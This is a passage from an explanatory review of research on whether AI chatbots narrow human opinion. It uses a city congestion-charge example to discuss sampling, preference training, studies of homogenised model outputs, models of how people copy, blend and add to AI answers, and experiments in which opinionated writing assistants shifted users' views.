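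A hard cutoff is also a doubtful description of real models. Peterson himself got much more varied lists of philosophers from chatbots when he asked for thinkers from particular regions, and *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) found that the diversity of knowledge in models' outputs was generally increasing. In the city example, the model still recommended "never" 2% of the time, so some residents would hear that answer and could repeat it. With a hard cutoff, they would have to find it elsewhere.

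Putting knowledge on a single line causes a different problem. In Peterson's model, rare knowledge is always far from the average, and AI never omits the middle. But a compromise can be rare too, as the rush-hour charge was after the city polarized, and a proposal to exempt nurses has no obvious place on a scale from "never" to "all day". The smoothing makes sense for quantities, since people who have heard of a £10 charge can easily imagine an £11 one. It makes less sense for reasons, since hearing that the charge will hurt delivery firms doesn't help anyone think of its effect on a church whose congregation drives in from the suburbs.

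The biggest difficulty is that the model rewards rare draws for bringing people closer to a truth, and it isn't obvious what would serve as that truth for opinions about the city charge. One candidate is the distribution of opinion that would exist without AI, but nobody can observe it, so nobody can reward a resident for moving the city towards it. Another is whatever residents think now, but that standard shifts whenever the "never" camp shrinks, so the city's distance from it is always zero. Generational turnover would then look the same as residents changing their minds.

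Other rewards might protect rare opinions. A political party that notices an unrepresented 10% of the electorate can win its votes, and a local journalist can write a story about the drivers' complaints. These rewards depend on how many people hold a view and how much they care, so they protect a view held by 10% of people better than one held by 1%. People directly affected, such as the drivers, don't need a reward to form their view, so it may survive among them even when everyone else has stopped looking for it.

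The model fits better where opinions depend on facts. For example, a chatbot's summary may discourage people from doing the work needed to find out whether small delivery firms would lose money under the charge. *Narrowing the Horizon* connects this loss of knowledge to opinion through agenda-setting, the influence of readily accessible information on what the public pays attention to. A resident who never learns what the charge would cost the drivers could support it without having weighed their argument.

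## How the range of model answers compares with human opinion

The AI source in Peterson's simulation cannot give very rare answers, but a real chatbot can in principle, because a language model gives every possible next token a probability and software draws one token at a time. Researchers therefore have to measure whether chatbots answer more narrowly than people, and the results depend heavily on what they count and which people they compare the models with.

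### Why answers can be narrower than the training data

Suppose a model has learned the city's opinions perfectly and is ready to answer "all day", "rush hour" and "never" with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Before the software draws an answer, it usually applies a temperature T, which changes each probability pᵢ to

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, they become 78%, 20% and 2%, nearly the same as in the sharpened model that shrank the "never" camp by a fifth in one turn of the loop. At zero, the model always recommends the all-day charge. Many systems also use top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p and discards the rest. If a single token decides the answer and p is 0.9, the first two options already add up to 90%, so "never" is discarded and no resident hears it.

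Preference training can sharpen answers much more. Developers reward highly rated answers and usually penalise the model for departing from its starting probabilities. The ideal result multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If all three answers get the same reward, their shares stay the same. If the reward for "all day" is just 0.1 higher than for the other two and β is 0.05, its share rises to 92%, and "never" falls to 2%.

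Automatic evaluators seem to prefer common answers. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested six evaluators, including two reward models trained on human preferences. All six tended to favour essays whose main argument also appeared in other essays on the same question. Among human-written essays, the shared argument won in 59% to 75% of debates, though the lowest figure could be due to chance. Shared arguments may sometimes be better, but a developer who trains a model on these scores will lose rare arguments regardless. Reward models are also less reliable where opinion is divided. In *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), 25 people rated each of 750 responses, and the reward models tracked the average rating less well when the raters disagreed.

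Models can also narrow the range by giving everyone the same balanced answer. Kim and colleagues asked five models from different companies whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five typically replied that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop chasing total sterility, a position that only two of nine human writers took. The answer is sensible, and a summary of several positions may teach a reader more than one opinionated essay would. But if everyone who asks reaches the same conclusion, the model has supplied only one view, even if it mentioned others.

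### What counts as variety

Suppose three companies each offer a chatbot. One always recommends the all-day charge, another the rush-hour charge and the third no charge. Each chatbot gives only one answer, but a resident who consults all three will hear every view. Now suppose that a single chatbot picks among the three answers at random. Its answers vary more than the city's opinions do, but they misrepresent the city because it recommends no charge a third of the time, while only 10% of residents oppose a charge.

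*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) found something like the random chatbot. When asked to name a country, 66% of American participants named the United States. Models named it twice in 820 answers and spread the rest over Japan, France, Canada and others. On this question, the models' answers were more varied than the people's and matched them badly.

Earlier research on models' opinions mostly examined whose views they express. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found that models' opinions clustered around those of one demographic group. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, point out that a model can represent every group and still offer only a small part of what those groups know. They also distinguish what a model gives by default from what a determined user can get out of it. By default, the models they tested used Euclid's argument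 in all ten attempts to prove that there are infinitely many primes, although mathematicians have published about 200 proofs.

### The "Artificial Hivemind" dispute

Jiang and colleagues made the best-known case that models answer alike. They took 100 open-ended requests based on real chats, such as writing a metaphor about time, and had 25 models each answer every request 50 times. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the embeddings were on a scale where identical texts score 1. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

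These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how high two different ideas would score. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues gave only the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed answers from 43 of the original models and compared pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. A metaphor about time as a river and one about time as a thief could therefore count as evidence of convergence. There is still some convergence, since the pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. The revised *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that unrelated answers are not a matched baseline.

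Schaeffer and colleagues also corrected the study's most famous example, in which metaphors about time supposedly formed two clusters, rivers and weavers. They had a model label what each of 2,150 original answers compared time to, and found that 90% used a river and 3% used weaving. This refutes the claim about two clusters, but the answers still show little variety. In a new set of answers from 15 more recent models, 81% used a river, and much of the variety came from answers that listed several metaphors instead of choosing one.

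People may compare time to a river as often as models do, since the metaphor goes back to Heraclitus. To check, Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to write their own metaphors, but dropped the results because they suspected that language models had written most of them. If they were right, AI use is already contaminating the human samples that researchers need to judge how narrow AI's answers are.

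### One-word answers

Parikh avoided both problems by asking for single words, which need no embeddings, and by using human answers collected around 2004. He put 96 requests such as "Name a tree" to 105 models, eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the models' trees. Twenty of the categories also appear in a study of American undergraduates, and the models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of them. On average, the most popular answer made up 69% of the models' answers, compared with 36% of the students' first answers.

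The students' second most common answers were often rare among the models. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of students, but it made up only 3 of 828 model answers. When Parikh gave each model a single vote, as each student had, the models produced the equivalent of 2.2 equally common answers per category, compared with 8.9 for the students. The comparison isn't exact, because the students listed as many examples as they could, but the gap is large, and a broader human sample would probably widen it.

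Naming a tree doesn't express a political opinion, however, and the concentration of answers varied greatly between categories. It was lowest for "Name a virtue", where the top answer, honesty, made up only 23% of responses. That category is also one of the closest to a question of values, so the figure for oak can't be assumed to hold for opinions.

### Arguments about public questions

The best evidence on opinions comes from Kim and colleagues, who compared models with people answering the same contested questions. The human writers were contributors to 195 online debates in the *New York Times* and 61 forums in the *Boston Review*. An argument counted as unique if no other argument from the same group, human or model, substantially overlapped with it. These are the results for the *Times*:

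| | Models, given only the question | Models, asked for diverse essays | Human writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main arguments that are unique | 3.4% | 45% to 82%, depending on the model | 65.3% |
| Supporting arguments that are unique, among essays with the same main argument | 9.1% | 22.9% | 41.0% |
| Essays strongly for or against the proposition | 63.4% | 66.4% | 76.1% |
| Essays supporting the proposition | 56.1% | 49.6% | 49.7% |

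The gap was smaller but still wide in the longer *Boston Review* essays, where 18% of the models' main arguments were unique, compared with 79% of the human ones. It persisted in six recent forums, most of which took place after three of the five models were trained, so the models' memory of old debates doesn't explain it.

The figure of 3.4% probably exaggerates how narrow models are. Kim and colleagues reduced each model's repeated answers to one representative argument, so the figure measures agreement among the five models and leaves out any variety within each. Debate editors also have good reason to invite people who will say different things, so nine invited essayists are likely to produce more distinct arguments than nine residents chosen at random.

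The last row of the table shows models taking sides in roughly human proportions, but it pools 97 debates. A model that supported the proposition in 56% of the debates, and took the same side every time it was asked about a given debate, would get the same score. The published totals therefore don't show how often a model changes sides on a single question. The first premise of the loop is well supported for the arguments a chatbot offers by default, but less well supported for the positions it takes.

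*Narrowing the Horizon* identifies which policy ideas disappear by comparing base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions of the same models that developers have trained further to serve as assistants. Eight families of open models answered 64 versions of a question about the best way to deal with climate change, 50 times each. The assistants mentioned renewable energy much more than the base models did, and mentioned nuclear energy, social and political change, and alternative economic systems much less. On poverty and homelessness, the assistants favoured universal basic income and retraining over reform of pensions or landlordism.

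*Narrowing the Horizon* describes some topics as appearing almost 50 times more often, but its figures are odds ratios, which make the changes sound larger than they are. The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times higher for large assistants than for base models. If a base model mentioned it in 30% of answers, an assistant would mention it in 95%, roughly three times as often. Declines can still be steep when measured as a share of answers. If a base model mentioned landlord reform in 10% of answers, an assistant would mention it in 0.5%. The prompts asked for the best or most promising approach, often in a single sentence, so the results show what a model puts first and are weak evidence of what it would include in a longer answer. Because the study compares assistants with another model, it can't establish whether their answers are narrower than the public's.

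### Where training loses variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published it at every stage of training. The version trained to reason step by step lost 62% of the base model's variety of meaning during fine-tuning and almost nothing afterwards. The general-purpose version lost 38% during fine-tuning and another 23% in preference training. The third version went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and kept 93% of that variety.

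Karouzos and colleagues attribute the reasoning version's early loss of variety to its training on answers written by just two other models. It lost the most variety in meaning on questions where perspectives matter, including 78% on PRISM, a set of conversations about contested values. Its answers there still contradicted one another fairly often, so some difference of position may have survived, or the model may have been inconsistent.

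Base models make more varied mistakes, so losing some of that variety was an improvement. In one set of programming tasks, only 38% of the drop in variety was among correct answers. Nobody can separate opinions about the city charge into correct and incorrect ones in the same way.

Fine-tuning may mostly strengthen preferences that the base model already has. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned a base model on about 1,000 examples, of which 30 taught it the form of a metaphor without mentioning time or rivers. When they then asked the model about time, it favoured comparing time to a river. When they added one training example comparing time to a sandwich, the model did not adopt that comparison and chose the river in 48% of its answers.

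Parikh found the same pattern with a different method. Given a short list of answers that models commonly choose, the base models he tested already ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In the largest model, fine-tuning did not change that ranking but sharpened the distribution, raising the favourite's average share of the probability from 44% to 58%.

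Fine-tuning can also introduce new favourites, although Fortier and colleagues conclude that it can't. In their own experiment, five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor were enough to make the model adopt it. When Parikh asked his largest base model 199 times to pick a word, it never answered "serendipity", but after fine-tuning that was its most common answer, at 14%. Developers who choose the fine-tuning examples can therefore add new favourites as well as strengthen existing ones.

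### Getting the variety back

Asking models for variety helps, but it recovers common human arguments much better than rare ones. When Kim and colleagues asked for a set of essays as different as possible, each model reproduced only 50% to 55% of the distinct human arguments. Gemini's arguments were more often unique than the human ones, yet it still missed 45% of the human arguments, because many of the additional arguments models produced were ones no human writer had made. Together, the five models recovered 98% of the arguments that several people had made and 68% of those that only one person had made.

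A request for originality can also produce a new consensus. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor prompts, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The most effective rewording cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. But the variety of answers rose only from the equivalent of 3.3 equally common ideas to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance.

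Consulting several companies' models adds less diversity of opinion than the number of models implies. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, had eleven models choose up to ten papers to cite from random sets of thirty, with the real authors and citation counts hidden. The models kept favouring the same papers, and even the best mixture of models retained 55% of the excess concentration. Eight human experts showed no comparable shared preference, although one of them did most of the selecting. The study covered only judgments of scientific papers, but it suggests that a resident who asks three chatbots about the city charge gets far fewer than three independent opinions.

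Changes in training can preserve more variety but reduce accuracy. The version of Olmo that kept 93% of its variety solved only 49% to 61% of school mathematics problems on a single attempt, while the reasoning version solved 93%. A specialised model may offer a better compromise. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, ClimateGPT, a model fine-tuned for climate questions, kept more variety than the general-purpose assistants, though it also neglected some topics.

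*What and Whose Knowledge?* compared the factual claims that 27 models made about 155 topics and found that newer models' claims were more diverse, though newer models are often narrower by another measure. The gains were especially large for GPT-5 and Gemma 3, but every model was still less diverse than ordinary web search. The top 40 Google results had a diversity equivalent to 3,110 equally common claims per topic, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. Letting models draw on search results narrowed the gap. Larger models tended to be less diverse than smaller ones.

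Parikh instead scored how unusual each model's one-word answers were compared with the other models'. Answers from GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional across releases, as did those from Claude models until some of the fifth generation moved away from the consensus. He found no clear overall trend once he separated small models from large ones. The two studies can both be right about GPT, since a model can state more facts while its one-word answers become more predictable. Neither study followed people's opinions over time, so it remains unknown whether a resident who asks a chatbot about the charge this year is more likely to hear a minority view than one who asked in 2023.

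## Copying, blending, choosing and adding as ways people take up AI output

How a chatbot's answer affects the variety of opinion depends on what people do with it. Suppose a chatbot recommends charging drivers £10 to enter the city centre. One resident drops her own figure and copies the chatbot's, which is called resampling. Another, who had £20 in mind, blends the two views by moving part of the way, to £18. A third selects, asking for several proposals and passing his favourite on to his neighbours. A fourth adds something new by pointing out that her hospital shift starts before the first bus arrives, which nobody had mentioned. Most people probably do all four at different times.

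### Copying

When a city's residents copy a chatbot that gives each view as often as they hold it, opinion changes only by chance (neutral drift), as in the Wright–Fisher model. *Model 1*, the first in a series of tutorial simulations of cultural evolution, applies the same random copying to people. Even if all N people copy, the variance of opinion falls by an average of 1/N per round, which is 2% in a village of 50 and 0.001% in a city of 100,000.

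This calculation assumes that each resident gets a separate draw. If the software instead shows everyone the same draw, and a quarter of residents adopt it, the expected shares are still 60, 30 and 10, but there is a 90% chance that the draw isn't "never", in which case the "never" camp shrinks to 7.5%. Something similar seems to happen with creative ideas. According to the review *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), each participant's ideas were about as diverse with ChatGPT as with a tool that didn't use AI, but the group's ideas as a whole were narrower, which the review attributes to shared sampling.

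### Blending and adding

People can blend only opinions that lie on a scale, such as the price of the charge. A resident who gives the model's answer m a weight of w moves from x to (1 − w)x + wm. In a city of any size, if everyone hears the same answer and gives it the same weight, each round multiplies the gap between any two residents by 1 − w and the variance, which depends on squared gaps, by (1 − w)². With a weight of 0.2, two residents who start £10 apart are £8 apart after one round and about £1 apart after ten.

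Blending narrows opinion even when the model is faithful. If each resident blends with a separate draw from the city's own distribution, the variance shrinks by a factor of (1 − w)² + w², which is 0.68 when w is 0.2. The same chatbot could therefore be harmless in a city of copiers and narrow opinion in a city of blenders. Experiments that report only the average change of opinion can't distinguish copying from blending. If participants moved 20% of the way to the model on average, everyone may have blended, or a fifth of them may have copied while the rest ignored it. When the model's answer matches the group's average, blending leaves 64% of the variance and copying leaves 80%.

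Darwin's critics raised the same problem for heredity, arguing that a trait that blends in every generation should soon stop varying. Boyd and Richerson replied for culture in 1985 that people copy inaccurately enough to replace the variety they lose. *Model 8*, from the same series of tutorials, simulates this reply. When each of 1,000 simulated people adopted the average of five others' values, the variance fell from 1 to zero. When people also misjudged each value they copied, with an error variance of 0.5, it settled at about 0.125.

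People can add variety through new ideas and observations as well as through mistakes. Suppose that after blending, each resident makes a change that depends neither on the model nor on what other residents add, and that these changes have a variance of s². Then

$$V_{t+1} = (1-w)^2 V_t + s^2, \qquad V^* = \frac{s^2}{1-(1-w)^2}$$

where V* is the level at which the variance settles.

| Weight on the model's answer | Variance left after five rounds of blending alone | Where the variance settles with adding | Additions needed to keep the current variety |
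|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60% | 10.3 s² | 31% |
| 0.2 | 11% | 2.8 s² | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1.3 s² | 87% |

The last column compares the standard deviation of each round's additions with that of current opinion. A small, steady supply of new ideas can preserve rare views among copiers. But when everyone blends with a weight of 0.2, each round's additions need a standard deviation 60% as large as that of existing opinion to keep opinion from narrowing.

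But variety never falls to zero as long as people keep adding, and the level it settles at doesn't depend on where it started. If s is £2, the standard deviation of preferred charges settles at £3.33 when w is 0.2 and at £2.31 when w is 0.5. Even if everyone in the city began with the same figure, their preferred charges would spread out to those levels.

The formula also requires residents to add different things. If everyone reads the same pollution report and raises their figure by £3, the average rises by £3 and the variance stays the same.

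A constant s² may be unrealistic too. *How subcultures emerge* (Tureček, Kozák and Slavík, 2023) describes a young seamstress who learns how long to make skirts from two established ones. If one makes short skirts and the other makes long ones, she can reasonably choose any length in between, but if their skirts are identical, she has little reason to depart from them. People's deviations may therefore shrink as their sources become more alike.

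Suppose the model recommends the city's average figure and residents move halfway towards it on average, with random scatter proportional to the gap between their own view and the model's. Variety then survives only if the scatter is large enough that at least 56% of residents either overshoot the model's figure or move away from it. With less scatter, the variance shrinks towards zero, even though people add something in every round.

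### Choosing

Selection raises the share of whatever people prefer. In *Model 3*, this means that people are more likely to copy one trait than another, though they can also favour particular sources. If view i has a share pᵢ and people pass it on at a relative rate fᵢ, its next share is

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i f_i}{\sum_j p_j f_j}$$

Suppose a chatbot offers the three policies in the proportions 60%, 30% and 10%, and residents pass on the rush-hour charge, which starts at 30%, at twice the rate of the others. After one round the shares are 46%, 46% and 8%, which is slightly more varied than before. If later answers follow the new shares and the preference stays the same, after five rounds the rush-hour charge has a 93% share and "never" has 1%. Selection can increase variety while the favourite is uncommon, then remove most of it later.

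Some preferences protect variety. A columnist who wants to write something surprising will favour a view only while it is rare, and residents with different needs will choose different policies. But nobody can choose a proposal that the chatbot never offers. Choices can also influence opinion through both what other people hear now and what later models learn.

### Anchoring

The blending formula assumes that people start each round from their latest view. An anchored person instead keeps a fixed weight on their original view. If a resident wants a £20 charge and the chatbot's answer is always £10, a weight of 0.2 on that answer moves either kind of resident to £18 after the first conversation. A resident who blends then moves to £16.40 and £15.12, and reaches £11.07 after ten conversations, while an anchored resident stays at £18. In a city of anchored residents, the variance of opinion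 falls to 64% of its original level and stays there as long as they all get the same answer.

An experiment with a single conversation can't distinguish the two, since both residents moved by £2. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, an established model of opinion discussed in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), includes this partial attachment to innate opinions. The attachment changes where a whole loop settles.

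Anchoring is most plausible when something keeps renewing a person's original view, as when a delivery driver pays the congestion charge every morning. It is less plausible for a resident who once read an article about congestion and has since forgotten it. Anchoring also preserves only the variety of opinion that people started with. A teenager who forms her first opinion of the charge by talking to a chatbot may stay anchored to the chatbot's answer.

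### Learners with expectations of their own

People also interpret what they hear in light of what they already find plausible. Researchers study the long-run effect of this as iterated learning, in which each person learns from someone who learned in the same way. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed a chain of learners who all start with the same prior, meaning the probability they give each hypothesis before seeing any evidence. Each learner uses Bayes' rule to update the prior on the previous learner's output, picks a hypothesis at random according to the updated probabilities, and uses it to produce output for the next learner. They proved that, as the chain gets longer, the probability that a learner picks a given hypothesis converges to that hypothesis's prior probability, provided the chain can get from any hypothesis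 to any other.

To see why, suppose learners already hold each hypothesis h as often as the prior predicts. The data d they produce will then be exactly as common as the next learner expects, and averaging over the data gives

$$\sum_d P(h \mid d)\,P(d) = P(h)$$

so the next learner's hypotheses follow the prior as well. A chain that starts elsewhere moves towards this state because the original evidence entered only once, while the prior acts on every learner.

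Their example of two competing languages can be adapted to the city. Each resident reads one post by the previous resident, decides for or against the charge, and writes a post. All of them are initially 60% inclined to support it. Half of the posts fit either view, and the other half indicate the writer's view correctly 95% of the time. If the first resident opposes the charge, the second has a 36% chance of supporting it, the third 50% and the fourth 56%, and the figure then approaches 60%. If the posts were more informative, it would still approach 60%, but more slowly.

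So iterated learning doesn't necessarily narrow opinion. If the shared prior is 60% for the all-day charge, 30% for rush hour and 10% for never, a chain that began with everyone backing the all-day charge would recover the other two views, which would never return under pure resampling. If the prior is 98%, 1% and 1%, the chain ends up narrow however diverse it starts. *Words as alleles* (2010) connects Bayesian learners to neutral drift, but according to *Neutral evolution* (2011), the direct mapping depends on the prior, on how learners choose from the posterior, and on each learner having just one teacher.

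The result changes if people always pick the likelier hypothesis instead of sampling. With the same posts, the residents in the example would support the charge 95% of the time in the long run, whether their initial inclination was 51% or 90%. In *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007) likewise found that cultural transmission can magnify weak biases. A slight shared leaning could therefore become a near-consensus without anyone holding it strongly.

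Real people don't share one prior, especially about politics. Navarro, Perfors and colleagues used simulations and an experiment in *When extremists win* to show that chains of learners with different priors don't settle on the average prior, because the most biased learners influence the result disproportionately. Suppose half the residents in the example started out 40% inclined to support the charge and the other half 99%. Their average is about 70%, but the chain settles at 76%, because the nearly certain residents hardly respond to what they read, while the others do respond to them. A chatbot with strong leanings could influence less certain people in the same way.

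Models seem to have something like priors. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses such chains to measure them. In the self-training experiments of Guo and colleagues, every generation started from the same base model. One line began with ordinary text and another with artificially regular text, yet after ten generations they scored almost the same, 0.31 and 0.33, on how consistently similar meanings had similar structures. Guo and colleagues call the link to iterated learning a structural correspondence, not a formal equivalence. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines whether models decide deterministically instead of sampling. If they do, a chain of their answers wouldn't simply reproduce their priors.

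Outside evidence can keep a chain of learners from ending up with only their prior beliefs. Navarro and colleagues note that when people talk about things they can observe, the chain ends closer to what those observations support. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) proves that without such observations, some Bayesian chains can still stay near their starting point if each learner receives a suitable amount of data.

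### Hard cases

A resident who rewords the chatbot's argument still copies its position, though she adds variety of wording. Rewording can also change the content. Mesoudi (2020) distinguishes cultural selection from biased transformation, in which people alter what they pass on in consistent directions, and argues that both can operate at once. If most residents forget the exemption for disabled drivers when they retell the chatbot's proposal, the exemption can disappear without anyone rejecting it. If they each alter the proposal differently, they add variety.

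Rejecting the chatbot's view can also add variety, but that variety still depends on the chatbot. Suppose a resident wants a £5 charge, hears the chatbot recommend £10, and lowers her figure to £4 in response. This is blending with a weight of −0.2, and if everyone reacted that way, the variance would grow by 44%. If the chatbot had said £2, the same reaction would have moved her to £5.60, so the added variance isn't fresh. Any evidence she adds from her own delivery round is fresh, even if the chatbot's answer prompted her to mention it.

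Combining two answers affects numbers and ideas differently. A resident who hears £5 and £15 and settles on £10 has averaged them, which reduces variety if others do the same. One who takes an exemption for nurses from one answer and pricing by vehicle weight from another may have created a position that nobody held before. Religious mixing can be seen in either way. *Evolutionary ethnobiology and cultural evolution* describes new doctrines that arose when an indigenous group combined its beliefs with Christianity, and notes that researchers can treat the result as a blend or as a set of separate beliefs from each tradition. Recombining ideas can create more positions, but it can't restore an idea that both sources leave out.

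The hardest case is a resident whom the chatbot persuades with a good reason. If she gives up a minority view, variety falls by as much as if she had copied without thinking. Unlike copying, though, her agreement can give other people evidence that the argument is sound, even when the view came entirely from the model. The strength of that evidence depends on how well she distinguishes sound arguments from unsound ones. If she would accept 90% of sound arguments and 10% of unsound ones, her endorsement multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by nine. If she would accept 90% of sound arguments and 80% of unsound ones, it multiplies the odds by only 1.125.

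### Testing for independence

Whether a person's contribution would have been the same if the model had given a different answer, or none, is a better test of independence than whether it resembles the model's output. A driver who has always opposed the charge may agree with a chatbot that answers "never" without having been influenced by it. The resident who hardened her view to £4 disagrees with the chatbot because of its answer.

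Researchers can estimate the average influence of a chatbot's answers by assigning them at random, though they can't see what any one person would have thought after a different answer. If half of a group hears £5, the other half hears £15, and their average views afterwards are £9 and £11, a £10 difference in answers has produced a £2 difference in views, an average weight of 0.2. Equal averages wouldn't prove that the answers had no influence, because some people may have moved towards the chatbot's answer while others moved away, so researchers need to compare the full range of views. They also need a group that doesn't use AI, because comparing two versions of a chatbot can't reveal what both leave out. If both discuss only traffic and pollution, neither group may think of the church whose congregation drives in from the suburbs.

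For factual claims, it may be possible to trace the evidence instead. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) count the distinct observations behind a set of reports, so a quotation or paraphrase adds nothing to the count. If three residents repeat a chatbot's summary of one traffic survey, that is one piece of evidence, but a resident who counts the cars on her own street supplies another. Separate observations from the same source aren't fully independent, since an unreliable source may get all of them wrong. This method is little help in deciding how much weight to give nurses' time against cleaner air, because people can disagree about that even when they have observed the same things.

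Both methods can miss indirect influence. A resident who has never used a chatbot may hear its argument from a neighbour, so an experiment that assigns chatbots to individuals will underestimate their effect unless it also compares whole neighbourhoods. A short study can also miss earlier influence. If a resident formed her opinion with a chatbot last year and ignores everything it says this week, her view would look independent in a week-long experiment.

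## What experiments show about people's ideas and opinions after using AI

Using a chatbot can change a person's wording, stated opinion and private belief by different amounts. For example, a resident who uses one to write to the council about the city charge may send a letter that sounds more certain than she is. She may express the same view to a pollster that afternoon, and may or may not still believe it next month. Researchers can measure wording easily and stated opinion fairly easily. They can't observe private belief, so the closest substitute is the answer people give on their own after they stop using the AI.

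### Changes in wording

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults about three political propositions each. Participants rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's own paragraph, and participants could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion. A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing which involved AI.

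The same people came across as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident when they wrote with AI. The AI-assisted paragraphs also gave more similar impressions than the human ones on 22 of 29 measures. The standard deviation of apparent confidence fell from 24.1 to 20.5, a 28% fall in variance, mainly because AI made hesitant people sound sure of themselves while those who already sounded confident changed little. If everyone in the city wrote to the council this way, the council might conclude that hardly anyone was undecided. Their positions could also appear further apart, since supporters and opponents of the charge would both sound firmer.

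Participants edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and in 63% of cases they preferred the AI version to their own. About half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better. Yet most disliked the idea of AI making them seem more extreme. In a second study, with 669 writers, warnings about such distortions changed neither how often people edited nor which version they chose. The researchers then used a reward model to pick drafts that stayed closer to the writer's stance. This reduced the distortion, but writers were less willing to accept the drafts.

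Readers also thought the AI-assisted writers were richer, better educated and more likely to be native English speakers. A delivery driver's objection to the charge might therefore read as if a solicitor had written it. The letter would still state his position but would reveal less about him. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review evidence of a similar loss outside the laboratory. Writing on Reddit and in scientific papers has become less varied in style, and Reddit posts now contain fewer clues to the writer's personality and background. These trends only suggest that AI is the cause, because the people who post and the subjects they discuss also change over time.

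### Changes in stated opinion

Research on opinionated writing assistants starts with *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023). In it, 1,506 Americans wrote at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others wrote with live suggestions from a version of GPT-3 set up to argue for one side.

People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the assistant's side, and the average opinion in their posts moved by half a standard deviation. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant called social media good for society, compared with 35% of the control group, a shift of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The posts therefore changed more than twice as much as the opinions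 people later reported. If a developer trained the next model on these posts, the training data would overstate how much the writers' opinions had changed.

Some participants probably accepted suggestions to finish quickly, since those who spent the least time writing moved the most. But even those who took four to six minutes moved by a third of a standard deviation, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text. A more serious weakness is that Jakesch and colleagues asked participants about their original opinions only at the end, when the assistant had already affected their memory of those opinions.

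*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in all. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. On a five-point scale, those who had a biased AI assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its side than those who wrote alone. Another group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing and moved less, so the information in the suggestions can't fully explain the effect. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words shifted their opinions.

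In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, felon voting rights, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with an AI assistant moved from their earlier position towards the assistant's, while the control group did not shift. Telling people about the assistant's bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the effect.

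AI can influence people who only read its output. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* reports a preregistered experiment from 2025 in which 2,004 people looked at mock search results. Those who saw an AI summary expressed attitudes, intentions and policy preferences closer to its stance than those who saw none did. The effect on attitudes was larger when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle.

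These experiments all show that AI can shift the average opinion, but not that it narrows the range of opinions. The average would shift by half a point if everyone moved half a point, which would leave the spread unchanged. It could shift just as much if one person in eight jumped from one end of the scale to the other, which could eliminate a minority view. The researchers were mostly worried about the average. Mor Naaman, who worked on both co-writing studies, told Science News, in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". The assistants were far more one-sided than an ordinary chatbot is likely to be, because Jakesch and colleagues wanted to find out what such tools could do.

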